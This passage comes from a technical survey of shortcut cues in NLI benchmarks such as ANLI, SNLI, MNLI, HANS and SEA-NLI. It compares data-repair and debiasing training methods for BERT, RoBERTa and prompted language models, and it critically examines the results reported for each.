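With the same training data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 47.6 points on the ANLI round written against BERT, but BERT was ahead on the two rounds written against RoBERTa. XLNet, which was never a target, also beat RoBERTa on those two rounds, although it did worse on MNLI. ANLI can show that a model has weaknesses, but it is a poor way to rank models when one of them was the target.

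The last row of the table shows that new cues replaced the old ones. A classifier trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI scored between 29 and 33 per cent on ANLI, no better than guessing, so the old cues no longer helped. With ANLI added to its training data, it scored up to 49.7 per cent. In rounds 2 and 3, giving RoBERTa the premise raised its accuracy by only 2.6 and 1.6 points. Workers were still writing hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and having to fool the target model discouraged only the habits it had already learned to exploit.

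Training on ANLI does little harm to performance on other datasets. Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with ANLI pairs, keeping the total the same. RoBERTa's scores on SNLI and MNLI barely changed, while its score on round 1 of ANLI rose from 48.0 to 73.3 per cent.

Training on ANLI makes a model more robust in some skills but not others. On Naik and colleagues' stress tests, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 per cent and on opposites from 81.6 to 85.9. Its score on the negation test rose only from 61.9 to 62.2, and on the word-overlap test it fell from 67.9 to 67.4. Nie and colleagues describe ANLI as particularly useful for all four tests, but RoBERTa improved substantially on only two. The model got better at what workers had chosen to write about. In the early rounds, they had often fooled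 the model with dates, ages and other numbers, which 38 per cent of the round 1 pairs and 32 per cent of the round 2 pairs in the development set involve.

### Changing the label with a small edit

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of existing pairs. For example, the premise "A man is playing the guitar" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is asleep". If an editor changes the premise to "A man is dozing beside his guitar", the pair becomes an entailment. The same hypothesis now appears once with both labels, so a model can't predict the label from the word *asleep* alone.

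Kaushik and colleagues built an NLI dataset in this way, and Saxon and colleagues later checked it for cues. RoBERTa scored 84.7 per cent with both sentences and 39.0 per cent with the hypothesis alone, about 5 points above always choosing the most frequent label. On SNLI, the hypothesis alone put it 38 points above that baseline. The edited dataset has only 8,300 training pairs, which gives a classifier less to learn from, but that can't fully explain the low score. RoBERTa scored 56.8 per cent from the hypotheses alone in Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues' MNLI sample, which was about the same size.

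The editing created a cue in the premise. RoBERTa scored 41.9 per cent with the premise alone, 8 points above the baseline. SNLI's premises contain no such cue, but when people rewrite premises to fit a label, their writing habits leave cues there too.

A model also learns from an edit only about the words that changed. Suppose editors turn 100 entailments into contradictions, 40 of them by adding *not* to the hypothesis. The dataset gains 40 contradictions with *not* and no entailments with it, which strengthens the existing link between *not* and contradiction. A model trained on these edits may learn to rely on *not* and give less weight to opposites such as "sunset" and "sunrise", which these editors happened not to use. Edited data are most useful when editors change labels in many different ways and remove *not* as often as they add it.

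### Generating pairs and filtering out the cues

Language models can supply new pairs much faster than editors can, but they reproduce the cues in their training data. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, dealt with this by checking each generated pair against a list of suspected cues:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI or MNLI to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. They also trained it to give a hypothesis a low probability when the label was wrong.
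2. They discarded generated pairs if a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the label. These pairs were usually ungrammatical or mislabelled.
3. They went through the rest in batches and calculated the z-statistic of each suspected cue among the pairs accepted so far. The cues were single words, pairs of neighbouring words, hypothesis length, the ratio of the two lengths, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT.
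4. They rejected a pair if it contained one of the cues most strongly linked to its own label.

For instance, if *sleeping* is strongly linked to contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions containing the word. It can still accept entailments containing it, which weakens the link. The filter rejected about 85 per cent of the pairs from Wu and colleagues' first SNLI generator. They therefore retrained the generator on the pairs from the original data that passed the filter, and trained it to avoid the words that had caused the other original pairs to fail.

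They combined the generated pairs with the original data in several ways. One version keeps all the original pairs and adds generated ones that pass the filter. A stricter version filters the original pairs as well. The table gives BERT's scores after training on each version. For the SNLI columns, BERT was trained on versions of SNLI, and for the others, on versions of MNLI.

| Training data | SNLI (%) | SNLI hard (%) | MNLI matched (%) | MNLI matched, hard (%) | HANS (%) |
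|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 90.7 | 81.8 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Both filtered | 88.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |

The stricter version gained 2.5 points on SNLI's hard subset and lost 2.4 on ordinary SNLI. This is roughly what we would expect if BERT relied less on cues that help on most of SNLI but mislead on the hard subset. The overall HANS score rose by 13.3 points, which could not have come from giving extra "non-entailment" answers at random.

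The gains may not all come from removing cues. The new training sets are nearly twice as large as the originals, and RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, vetted the generated pairs, so BERT may have learned something from RoBERTa's predictions. Stronger models also gained less. Adding filtered pairs to MNLI raised the HANS score by 8.2 points for BERT, 5.0 for RoBERTa-base and 2.9 for RoBERTa-large.

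Wu and colleagues list a HANS score of 59.6 per cent for AFLite, below their own result, but the two scores do not seem to measure the same thing. The 59.6 is exactly the average of Le Bras and colleagues' three scores on non-entailed pairs. If the AFLite model also got nearly all the entailed pairs right, as models usually do, its overall score would be about 80 per cent. The model was also a large RoBERTa rather than BERT.

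The confidence check in step 2 makes the data easier, because Wu and colleagues delete pairs that are hard for a model, in case they contain mistakes. AFLite does the reverse, deleting easy pairs in case they contain cues. In Saxon and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa scored 95.6 per cent on the new version of SNLI and 96.9 per cent on the new version of MNLI, compared with about 91 and 88 per cent on the originals. The new versions may be good for training, but as tests they would make RoBERTa look better than it is.

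Cues also remained in the new datasets. Given only the hypothesis, RoBERTa scored 65.3 per cent on the new SNLI and 57.1 per cent on the new MNLI, down from 71.6 and about 60 on the originals. The SNLI score is weak evidence of how well the filter works, because Saxon and colleagues appear to have tested the version that keeps all the original pairs, judging by the dataset's size.

### Synthetic data without a filter

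Wu and colleagues warned that adding unfiltered pairs from their generator would strengthen the cues. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected the same and tested it with Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model. They fine-tuned one copy to classify MNLI pairs and another to write them. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the generated pairs, or the same number of original MNLI pairs. They repeated this with six classifiers whose initial training ranged from no MNLI pairs to almost all of them.

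If synthetic data reinforced the overlap shortcut, adding it should raise the MNLI score and lower the HANS score. This happened clearly for only one of the six classifiers, which was initially trained on 20,000 pairs. The classifier initially trained on almost all of MNLI also scored lower on HANS, but its score did not fall steadily as the amount of synthetic data grew. Adding original pairs usually raised the HANS score more than adding synthetic pairs did, or lowered it less.

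Their counts suggest that the effect was small because complete overlap became more common in the synthetic data without becoming a much more reliable cue for entailment. It occurred in 3.9 per cent of the generated entailments, compared with 1.6 per cent of MNLI's. But the share of complete-overlap pairs that were entailments hardly changed, at 91.7 per cent in the synthetic data and 89.9 per cent in the original.

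Zhang and Pavlick also checked that the experiment could detect a harmful cue by selecting synthetic pairs so that every entailment, and no other pair, had complete overlap. After training on these, the classifier's accuracy on HANS's misleading overlap pairs fell towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore seriously harm a classifier if no examples contradict the cue.

These results probably don't apply to data from a model that is only given instructions. Zhang and Pavlick's generator was trained on MNLI and largely reproduced its mix of pairs, whereas the prompted models that Proebsting and Poliak studied produced data with much stronger cues than crowd workers' data had.

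### The audit of SEA-NLI

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built *SEA-NLI*, a benchmark that tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. They tried to prevent cues during writing, filtered the data for remaining cues, and then measured what was left. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. This is a contradiction because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

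Like the 2022 NLI dataset WANLI, SEA-NLI combines machine writing with human review. GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs from Wikipedia topics, in English and a local language. The instructions required the three hypotheses for a premise to differ in length by no more than four words. They also ruled out entailments that reused much of the premise's wording, and contradictions made just by adding "not". In a pilot, words such as *might* and *perhaps* had marked neutral hypotheses, so the researchers banned those too.

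They then kept only pairs that two classifiers got wrong. One was a simple classifier that used word counts, and the other was DeBERTa, a strong encoder already trained for NLI. Only about 2 per cent of the pairs passed at first, and GPT-5.2 rewrote the rest up to three times. The "normal" set contains pairs that passed without rewriting, and the "hard" set contains rewritten ones.

Mislabelled pairs tend to survive this kind of filter, as they probably do in SNLI's hard subset. Native speakers therefore reviewed every pair and changed 8.9 per cent of the labels, so that the benchmark would not count models' correct answers as errors.

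Chomphooyod and colleagues tested two rules that need no understanding of the text. One labels the pairs with the highest word overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the lowest as neutral. The other does the same with hypothesis length. The scores are weighted F1, an average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Rule | Unfiltered pairs (%) | Normal set (%) | Hard set (%) |
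|---|---|---|---|
| Guess by word overlap | 56.95 | 54.09 | 39.66 |
| Guess by hypothesis length | 51.02 | 39.02 | 54.04 |

On the hard set, guessing by overlap lost most of its advantage, but guessing by length worked better than before any filtering. On the normal set, length helped little, but overlap was almost as useful as it was at the start. The word-count classifier could hardly have removed the overlap cue, because it adds up a weight for each word and can't check whether the two sentences share words.

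Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the length result to the hard set having too many entailments. They may be right, but a model could still benefit from the imbalance. They also say they found no patterns, including length, that would let models take a shortcut, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 54 per cent.

They also gave two prompted language models only the hypotheses. The models scored between 21 and 29 per cent, which the researchers took as evidence against cues because random guessing would score 33.3. But without a premise the sensible answer is often "neutral", and a model that always gave it would have a weighted F1 of only 16.7 per cent on a balanced set. The models had also not been trained on SEA-NLI, so they had no chance to learn its particular cues. This matters because ANLI's hypotheses looked free of cues until a classifier was trained on them.

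### What removing a known cue guarantees

If all three labels are equally common at every level of word overlap, any model that uses only overlap will be right a third of the time on that dataset, however it was trained. A test balanced in this way gives the reference score in the working definition of robustness bias, where a shortcut does no better than a random guess. Balancing therefore removes the part of the bias that comes from overlap. Keeping only the pairs that a model gets wrong does not have this effect.

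Removing one cue can also create another. Suppose a dataset has 100 entailments and 100 non-entailments, with the following mix of overlap and length:

| Pairs | High overlap, short | High overlap, long | Low overlap, short | Low overlap, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Non-entailment | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

At first, 40 per cent of the entailments are long, compared with 50 per cent of the non-entailments, so being long is a weak cue for non-entailment. If a researcher deletes all the high-overlap pairs, 75 per cent of the remaining entailments are long, while the figure for non-entailments is still 50 per cent. This removes the overlap cue, but being long is now a cue for entailment, and a stronger one than before. Researchers therefore have to look for cues again after each repair by training classifiers on the repaired data.

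## Repairing the training

Researchers can also leave the data unchanged and change how a model learns from them. Most of these methods reduce the influence of pairs that a model can solve from a cue alone, so that it learns more from the other pairs. The methods differ in how much researchers must know about the cues beforehand.

### The product of experts

One common method is the product of experts, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), He, Zha and Wang (2019), and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) applied to NLI. It pairs the main model with a cue-only model, which may see just the hypothesis, for example, or just a few measures of word overlap. During training, the program adds together the log-probabilities that the two models give each label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language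 Inference*, write this as:

combined prediction = softmax( log p + log b )

Here *p* stands for the main model's probabilities and *b* for the cue-only model's. The softmax rescales the results so they add up to 1. The loss depends on the combined prediction, but in most versions training updates only the main model's weights. At test time, researchers use only the main model.

The gradient on the right label's score determines how strongly a training pair pushes that score up. Its size is 1 minus the combined probability of the right label. Suppose there are three labels and the main model still gives each a probability of 0.33. In ordinary training, the gradient is 0.67. If the cue-only model gives the right label 0.8, the combined probability is also 0.8, because the main model does not yet favour any label, and the gradient shrinks to 0.2.

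| Cue-only model's probability for the right label | Gradient while the main model is guessing | Gradient once the main model gives the right label 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The middle row is the same as in ordinary training because a cue-only model that guesses has no effect. In the bottom row, the cue-only model gives 0.85 to one of the wrong labels, so the pair still causes large updates to the main model even after it has learned the right answer.

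In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 high-overlap pairs were entailments, so a model that used only overlap learned to give entailment a probability of 0.9. If a cue-only model supplies that 0.9, the main model can give both labels 0.5 and the combined prediction is still 0.9. Learning the overlap rule would not improve the main model's contribution to that prediction, and the rule disappears when researchers drop the cue-only model.

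This works exactly only if the cue-only model's confidence matches the cue's reliability. Suppose it gives entailment 0.99 on all 1,000 pairs. The loss is still lowest when the combined prediction is 0.9, so the main model has to compensate by giving entailment only about 0.08. It has then learned the reverse shortcut, that high overlap means non-entailment. On HANS, this would raise the score on non-entailed pairs and lower it on entailed ones.

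*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) quotes scores for Clark and colleagues' model that fit this pattern. The model correctly classified 71.2 per cent of the non-entailed pairs and 64.7 per cent of the entailed ones, compared with 26.7 and 98.1 per cent for an ordinary BERT. The scores alone aren't enough to establish that an overconfident cue-only model was the cause.

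### Naming the cue in advance

The cue-only model can remove only cues it can detect, so in the simplest version researchers must already know the cue. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on BERT with cue-only models for three cues. The table gives accuracy after training with the product of experts. The column for other datasets averages accuracy on RTE, SICK, SciTail and a diagnostic test.

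| Cue targeted | HANS | SNLI hard subset | Other datasets | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 63.8 | 72.2 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Word overlap | 71.0 | 71.4 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
| Anything in the hypothesis | 63.8 | 71.8 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Sentence length | 59.5 | 72.3 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| All three at once | 61.5 | 71.3 | 55.9 | 81.2 |

Targeting overlap raised the HANS score by 7.2 points but slightly lowered the scores in the other columns. The gain on HANS is unsurprising, because the cue-only model checked whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise and whether all its words appeared in the premise, which are almost exactly two of the rules HANS was designed to defeat. Targeting the hypothesis did not help even on SNLI's hard subset, where cues in the hypothesis tend to mislead.

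Targeting all three cues together left BERT worse on HANS than ordinary training did. Liu and colleagues had more success with a simpler method that multiplies each pair's loss by 1 minus the cue-only model's probability for the right label. They trained one model against each cue in this way and combined the three models' predictions, which gave 72.5 per cent on HANS and 84.5 on MNLI. However, they compared this result with a single BERT, and combining models often improves accuracy by itself.

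### Letting a weak model find the cues

Sanh and colleagues used a weak model in place of the cue-only one, so they did not have to name a cue. The weak model was a TinyBERT with 4 million parameters, trained on the same MNLI pairs as the main BERT model, which had 110 million. It scored 67 per cent on MNLI but only 0.4 per cent on HANS's non-entailed pairs, so it almost always followed the overlap rule.

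To see what else the weak model had learned, the researchers examined 1,000 training pairs that it had confidently mislabelled. In 43 per cent of them, it answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43 per cent, it answered "entailment" and the sentences shared at least five words. The model had therefore learned the two best-known cues in MNLI by itself. The researchers also noticed that it associated words such as *dull* and *boring* with contradiction, but they did not investigate this.

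They then trained BERT against the weak model and averaged the results over six runs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

The product of experts raised the score on non-entailed pairs by 30 points but lowered it on entailed pairs by 17, so the overall HANS score rose only from 62.4 to 68.8. Adding the ordinary loss back in reversed most of the drop in MNLI accuracy and lowered the overall HANS score only to 67.9. Scores on the hard subset of MNLI hardly changed under either method.

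An ordinary model early in training can also serve as the weak model. In the 2020 paper where they planted digits in MNLI, Utama and colleagues used a BERT trained on just 2,000 pairs, because models tend to learn cues before exceptions. Sanh and colleagues report that using this kind of weak model in the product of experts gave 86.1 per cent on the entailed pairs and 55.2 per cent on the non-entailed ones, close to the result with TinyBERT.

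In both versions, a weak model may also label some pairs correctly because the inference is easy. The main model then learns less from those pairs, although they may contain no cue. AFLite has the same problem when it deletes pairs that a classifier easily labels correctly.

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, weakened the second model differently, by hiding word order from it. They then removed the part of the main model's representation that pointed in the same direction as this bag-of-words model's representation. For example, if the main representation were (3, 4) and the bag-of-words model used only the first number, (0, 4) would remain. Their main model was a recurrent network that turns each sentence into a single list of numbers, which makes this removal easier than in BERT.

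They found this more effective than trying to remove label information from the embeddings of individual words. It also worked without a list of cues, which matters because even words as ordinary as *also* can make a model more likely to predict "neutral". They had first tried adding up to 50,000 copies of training pairs that contradict a known cue, but this only slightly reduced the model's reliance on that cue.

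### Sorting the examples into groups

Other methods divide the training pairs into groups by label and by whether they contain a cue. High-overlap entailments might form one group and high-overlap non-entailments another. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

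In the example with 900 entailments and 100 counterexamples, following the overlap cue gave a lower average loss than guessing. But the worst group's loss is 2.303 with the cue and 0.693 with guessing, so guessing is better under group DRO. Drawing the inference is best under either objective.

Last-layer retraining takes less compute. Researchers train a model normally, freeze everything except the final layer, and retrain that layer on a sample with the same number of pairs from each group. This can help only if the frozen part of the model already contains the information needed for the inference.

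Both methods require each pair to be assigned to a group, which normally means someone has to know the cue. Just Train Twice (JTT) instead trains a first model, treats the training pairs it gets wrong as a group, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also start from a weak model's errors. They take a pair that the weak model labels correctly and mix its representation with that of a pair the model gets wrong, where both have the same correct label. The pair the model gets wrong contributes up to half of the mixture. For instance, a high-overlap entailment might take on features of a low-overlap one, making overlap less useful for recognising entailments.

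They compared their method with earlier ones on BERT, using five runs for each. The stress tests are those of Naik and colleagues.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 |
| Weak model, as in Sanh and colleagues | 83.8 | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| JTT | 84.1 | 71.8 | 62.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4 | 72.3 | 63.1 |
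| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 |

The earlier methods gained 7 to 10 points on HANS but at most 0.2 on the stress tests. Only interpolated learning clearly improved both. But its inventors ran the comparison, and such results depend partly on how carefully researchers tune the competing methods.

Methods that focus on errors also risk focusing on labelling mistakes. Among the MNLI examples with complete overlap, 727 are non-entailments and roughly 6,500 are entailments. If annotators had mislabelled 5 per cent of those entailments, there would be more than 300 false counterexamples among the real ones. When Korakakis and colleagues deliberately corrupted 5 per cent of the training labels, BERT's MNLI score was 41.8 per cent with ordinary training, 36.9 with JTT and 35.9 with group DRO. The order is plausible, but so few wrong labels should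 not have halved the accuracy of ordinary training. The experiment may have had some other problem.

### Hiding what the hypothesis gives away

Another approach targets the model's representation of the hypothesis. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, began with a task that hypothesis cues can't solve, which is to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. There are too many possible premises to do this directly, but Bayes' rule turns the goal into one that an ordinary classifier can approximate:

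log p(premise | hypothesis, label) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + constant

The first term rewards a model for predicting the label from the whole pair, and the second penalises it if the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label. The researchers applied the penalty by attaching a hypothesis-only classifier to the part of the model that encodes the hypothesis. Training improves this classifier but reverses its gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes in ways that make the label harder for the classifier to predict. In a second version, they replaced some premises with random ones and penalised the model for still predicting the original label.

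They first tried both versions on an artificial task in which one letter entails another if the two are the same. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ended in *c*. An ordinary model learned to rely on the *c* and scored 50 per cent when it was removed. With a strong enough penalty, the first version scored 100 per cent.

The results on real data were weaker. The researchers trained a recurrent network on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. The first version beat ordinary training on nine of them, by 0.2 to 6.5 points. But it lost 1.8 points on SNLI's hard subset, where ignoring the hypothesis cues should have helped.

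The second version produced much larger gains on a few datasets, up to 31 points. The table shows its four largest gains alongside the scores for always predicting the most frequent label, which Poliak and colleagues measured in 2018.

| Test set | Ordinary training (%) | Random premises (%) | Most frequent label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| ADD-1 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
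| SPR | 52.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 50.9 | 57.0 | 57.5 |

All four scores are close to what the model would get by giving every pair the same label. This is a likely explanation for the scores, given how Belinkov and colleagues chose their settings. They tried six values for each of two settings and, for each target dataset, kept the combination that did best on that dataset's development set. This procedure could select a combination that made the model give the most frequent label nearly every time. The model they selected for ADD-1 was 49.6 points worse than the ordinary model on SNLI itself.

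The same objection applies to other debiasing methods if researchers tune them on HANS. The researchers are then using knowledge of the test's cue to choose the model, even if the method itself doesn't require anyone to name one. It would be fairer to tune on one challenge set and report results on another that tests for a different cue.

### Eight methods on BERT and RoBERTa

In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava tested eight debiasing methods on models fine-tuned on MNLI. They defined most of the groups with the programs that detect their verified cues, so nobody had to label those groups by hand. They also applied the methods to a toxicity task, where models judge online comments that mention groups such as Muslims or women. For that task, the table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

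| Method | BERT, HANS (%) | RoBERTa, HANS (%) | BERT, toxicity (%) | RoBERTa, toxicity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 0.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Product of experts, weighted by group | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 64.7 ± 1.0 | 61.8 ± 0.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 51.3 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.0 | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 72.1 ± 0.3 |

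The group-weighted product of experts did best on HANS, raising BERT's score by 12.6 points and RoBERTa's by 4.1. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary training. On HANS, BERT's average accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5.4 to 36.5 per cent, while its accuracy on entailed pairs must have fallen from 99.4 to about 93.5 per cent, so the gain is not just a shift towards predicting "non-entailment". Ravuru and Srivastava say that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97 per cent for every method except LEACE, but their other scores imply lower figures for this method and only about 85 per cent for JTT on BERT.

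The results vary widely between seeds. With the plain product of experts, the three BERT runs rejected 37.4, 50.9 and 74.7 per cent of the non-entailed overlap pairs. The 1.2-point difference between the two versions on HANS is therefore too small to favour either. JTT raised BERT's HANS score by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

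It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the overlap cue. In another experiment, the researchers gave the cue-only model just ten single words, chosen by pointwise mutual information, so it couldn't detect overlap. BERT's score on the non-entailed overlap pairs still rose from 9.5 to 40.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain with the full set of cues. This result comes from one seed, and scores vary so much between seeds that it is only tentative evidence that the product of experts helps on HANS partly by making a model more cautious in general.

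The HANS gain did not carry over to ANLI in any useful way. After training with the product of experts, BERT scored 22.9, 28.4 and 29.9 per cent on ANLI's three rounds, and RoBERTa scored 31.8, 27.4 and 29.8, all below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. BERT's scores on rounds 2 and 3 are close to the 28.9 and 28.8 per cent that Nie and colleagues reported for an ordinary BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, though the comparison is rough because the training data differed.

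The ranking reversed on the toxicity task, where last-layer retraining was the best method, although it didn't improve BERT's robustness on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a final layer can correct for mentions of identity, which mostly push a model towards one label, but not for cues spread over all three NLI labels. The HANS scores in the table come from the original version of last-layer retraining, which was unstable on BERT, with MNLI accuracy between 51.5 and 79.7 per cent. A more stable version, used for the toxicity scores, also failed to improve BERT's robustness and lowered its MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points.

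This conflicts with the 72.3 per cent that Korakakis and colleagues report for BERT on HANS after last-layer retraining. The studies may have defined the groups differently, and their ordinary BERT models differed by 10 points on HANS before retraining. Last-layer retraining remains an uncertain remedy for NLI until someone tests it with the same groups and starting models.

Last-layer retraining also did well when Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their test with edited pairs, which measures how far a label's probability shifts when a cue is removed. Its stable variant reduced BERT's average shift by 62 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the product of experts. But a model that becomes less confident in all its answers will also show smaller shifts, so the reduction does not prove that the model relies less on the cues.

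### Training with the counterexamples taken out

Most of these methods give more weight to pairs that contradict a cue. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) removed such pairs from the training set and tested models only on pairs of this kind. They propose this as a way to evaluate models because they doubt that researchers can ever clean a dataset completely and think that subtle cues are harder to study in data that look clean.

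They identified the counterexamples in three ways:

- **Slow learning:** the pairs that a RoBERTa model learns most slowly during training.
- **Hypothesis only:** the pairs that a model learns most slowly when it sees just the hypothesis.
- **Minority labels:** the pairs whose label is uncommon among similar pairs, after a program has sorted the data into clusters.

For MNLI, this left 79 per cent of the training pairs. Across four datasets, three of them for NLI, removing the counterexamples from training lowered accuracy on the test counterexamples by an average of 10.1, 15.8 and 31.8 points for the three methods respectively. Some test pairs may be mislabelled, which would lower every score but can't explain the drop between two models tested on the same pairs.

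Adding a few counterexamples back to the training set helped a great deal, but further gains required many more. Standard debiasing methods brought little or no improvement. This would be expected from the arithmetic of the product of experts, because without counterexamples there are no pairs whose gradients it can increase. Sanh and colleagues found something similar when they added a digit to the hypothesis to indicate the label. Their method helped when the digit was sometimes wrong, but it helped less as the digit came closer to always being right.

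### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A model that stops using a cue will usually lose accuracy on test data where the cue is reliable. In the first section's example, a model scored 96 per cent with a shortcut, but would have scored about 73 per cent if it had guessed on the pairs where it used the shortcut. The difference of about 23 points was not evidence of inference, so losing it corrects an inflated score.

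But debiasing can also do harm. It reduces the influence of many pairs that contain useful information, and a cue can be a sensible default when a sentence leaves something open. *Mind the Trade-off*, another 2020 paper by Utama and colleagues, addressed this with a method called confidence regularisation. They first train a model normally, then train a second model to reproduce its probabilities. They make these target probabilities less confident on pairs that a cue-only model solves easily, so the second model still learns from every pair but does not learn to be very confident when a cue would be enough.

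In the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, confidence regularisation reached 71.9 per cent on HANS and lowered MNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 for the product of experts. Performance on HANS can therefore improve with little loss of ordinary accuracy. However, confidence regularisation scored 62.5 per cent on the stress tests, slightly below ordinary training, so it did not make BERT more robust in general.

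### Cues that remain inside the model

Even if a debiased model does better on a challenge set, its internal representations may still contain the cue. Korakakis and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Mendelson and Belinkov that debiasing can make cues more prominent in the representations, and their own measurements support it. They used the minimum description length method to measure how easily a classifier could extract word overlap from the representations, and expressed the result as compression. If the overlap values take 1,000 bits to list on their own, a compression of 2.9 means they take about 345 with the model's representations.

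Compression was 2.9 for the ordinary BERT, 3.4 with a weak model, 3.9 with the product of experts and 4.5 with confidence regularisation. Last-layer retraining is a useful check because it leaves the representations unchanged and so should give the same result as ordinary training. Its compression was 3.0. The figures for the product of experts are identical to those for JTT on every cue, including the standard deviations, so one set may be a copying error. Interpolated learning had the lowest value, 2.7, but this is within the margin of error of ordinary training.

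A cue can be easier to extract from a model without the model relying on it more. All the debiased models did better on HANS than the ordinary one. To correct for overlap, a model has to detect it, and the overconfident cue-only model described earlier would strongly push the main model to do so. But if someone later fine-tunes the debiased model on new data with the same cue, the final layer could easily start using it again.

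Belinkov and colleagues warn of a related problem with adversarial training. An encoder can learn to represent the cue in a way that the classifier trained against it cannot detect but another classifier could. A low score for the first classifier is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has removed the cue.

When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the cues completely from BERT's representations, accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.1 to 62.6 per cent on SNLI. This fits Joshi and colleagues' argument that a model needs overlap and negation for many correct inferences.

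## Shortcuts in large language models answering from a prompt

Unlike a fine-tuned encoder, a prompted large language model can answer without first training on a benchmark's labelled pairs. If it still answers correctly after a tester deletes every noun, there are at least three possible reasons. It may have learned similar cues from ordinary text during pre-training. It may have memorised the answers from online copies of the benchmark. Or it may already have learned whether the hypothesis is true, and can answer without the premise.

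Some prompted models have probably also trained on labelled NLI pairs. Flan 2021, a collection of datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, includes MNLI. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) took their MNLI training pairs from Flan 2021 in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*. A model trained on such a collection could learn MNLI's cues much as BERT does, even if it never saw the test pairs.

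### Answering from prior knowledge

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *attestation bias* for the tendency to answer "entailment" because the hypothesis is familiar from the training text. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but a model that has learned who owns YouTube can answer correctly without using the premise. If the sentences are swapped, the hypothesis is still a well-known fact, but it no longer follows from the premise, because a company can own something it did not buy.

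The tests covered LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which newer models have since surpassed. Each prompt included four solved examples, because some models scored close to chance without them. The sentence pairs came from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which both sentences in a pair mention the same two things and differ only in the relation between them.

McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the relation in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailment" if it had called the hypothesis true, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM 2.0 times. In a manual check, about 10 per cent of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, so a few of the "entailment"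 answers were correct.

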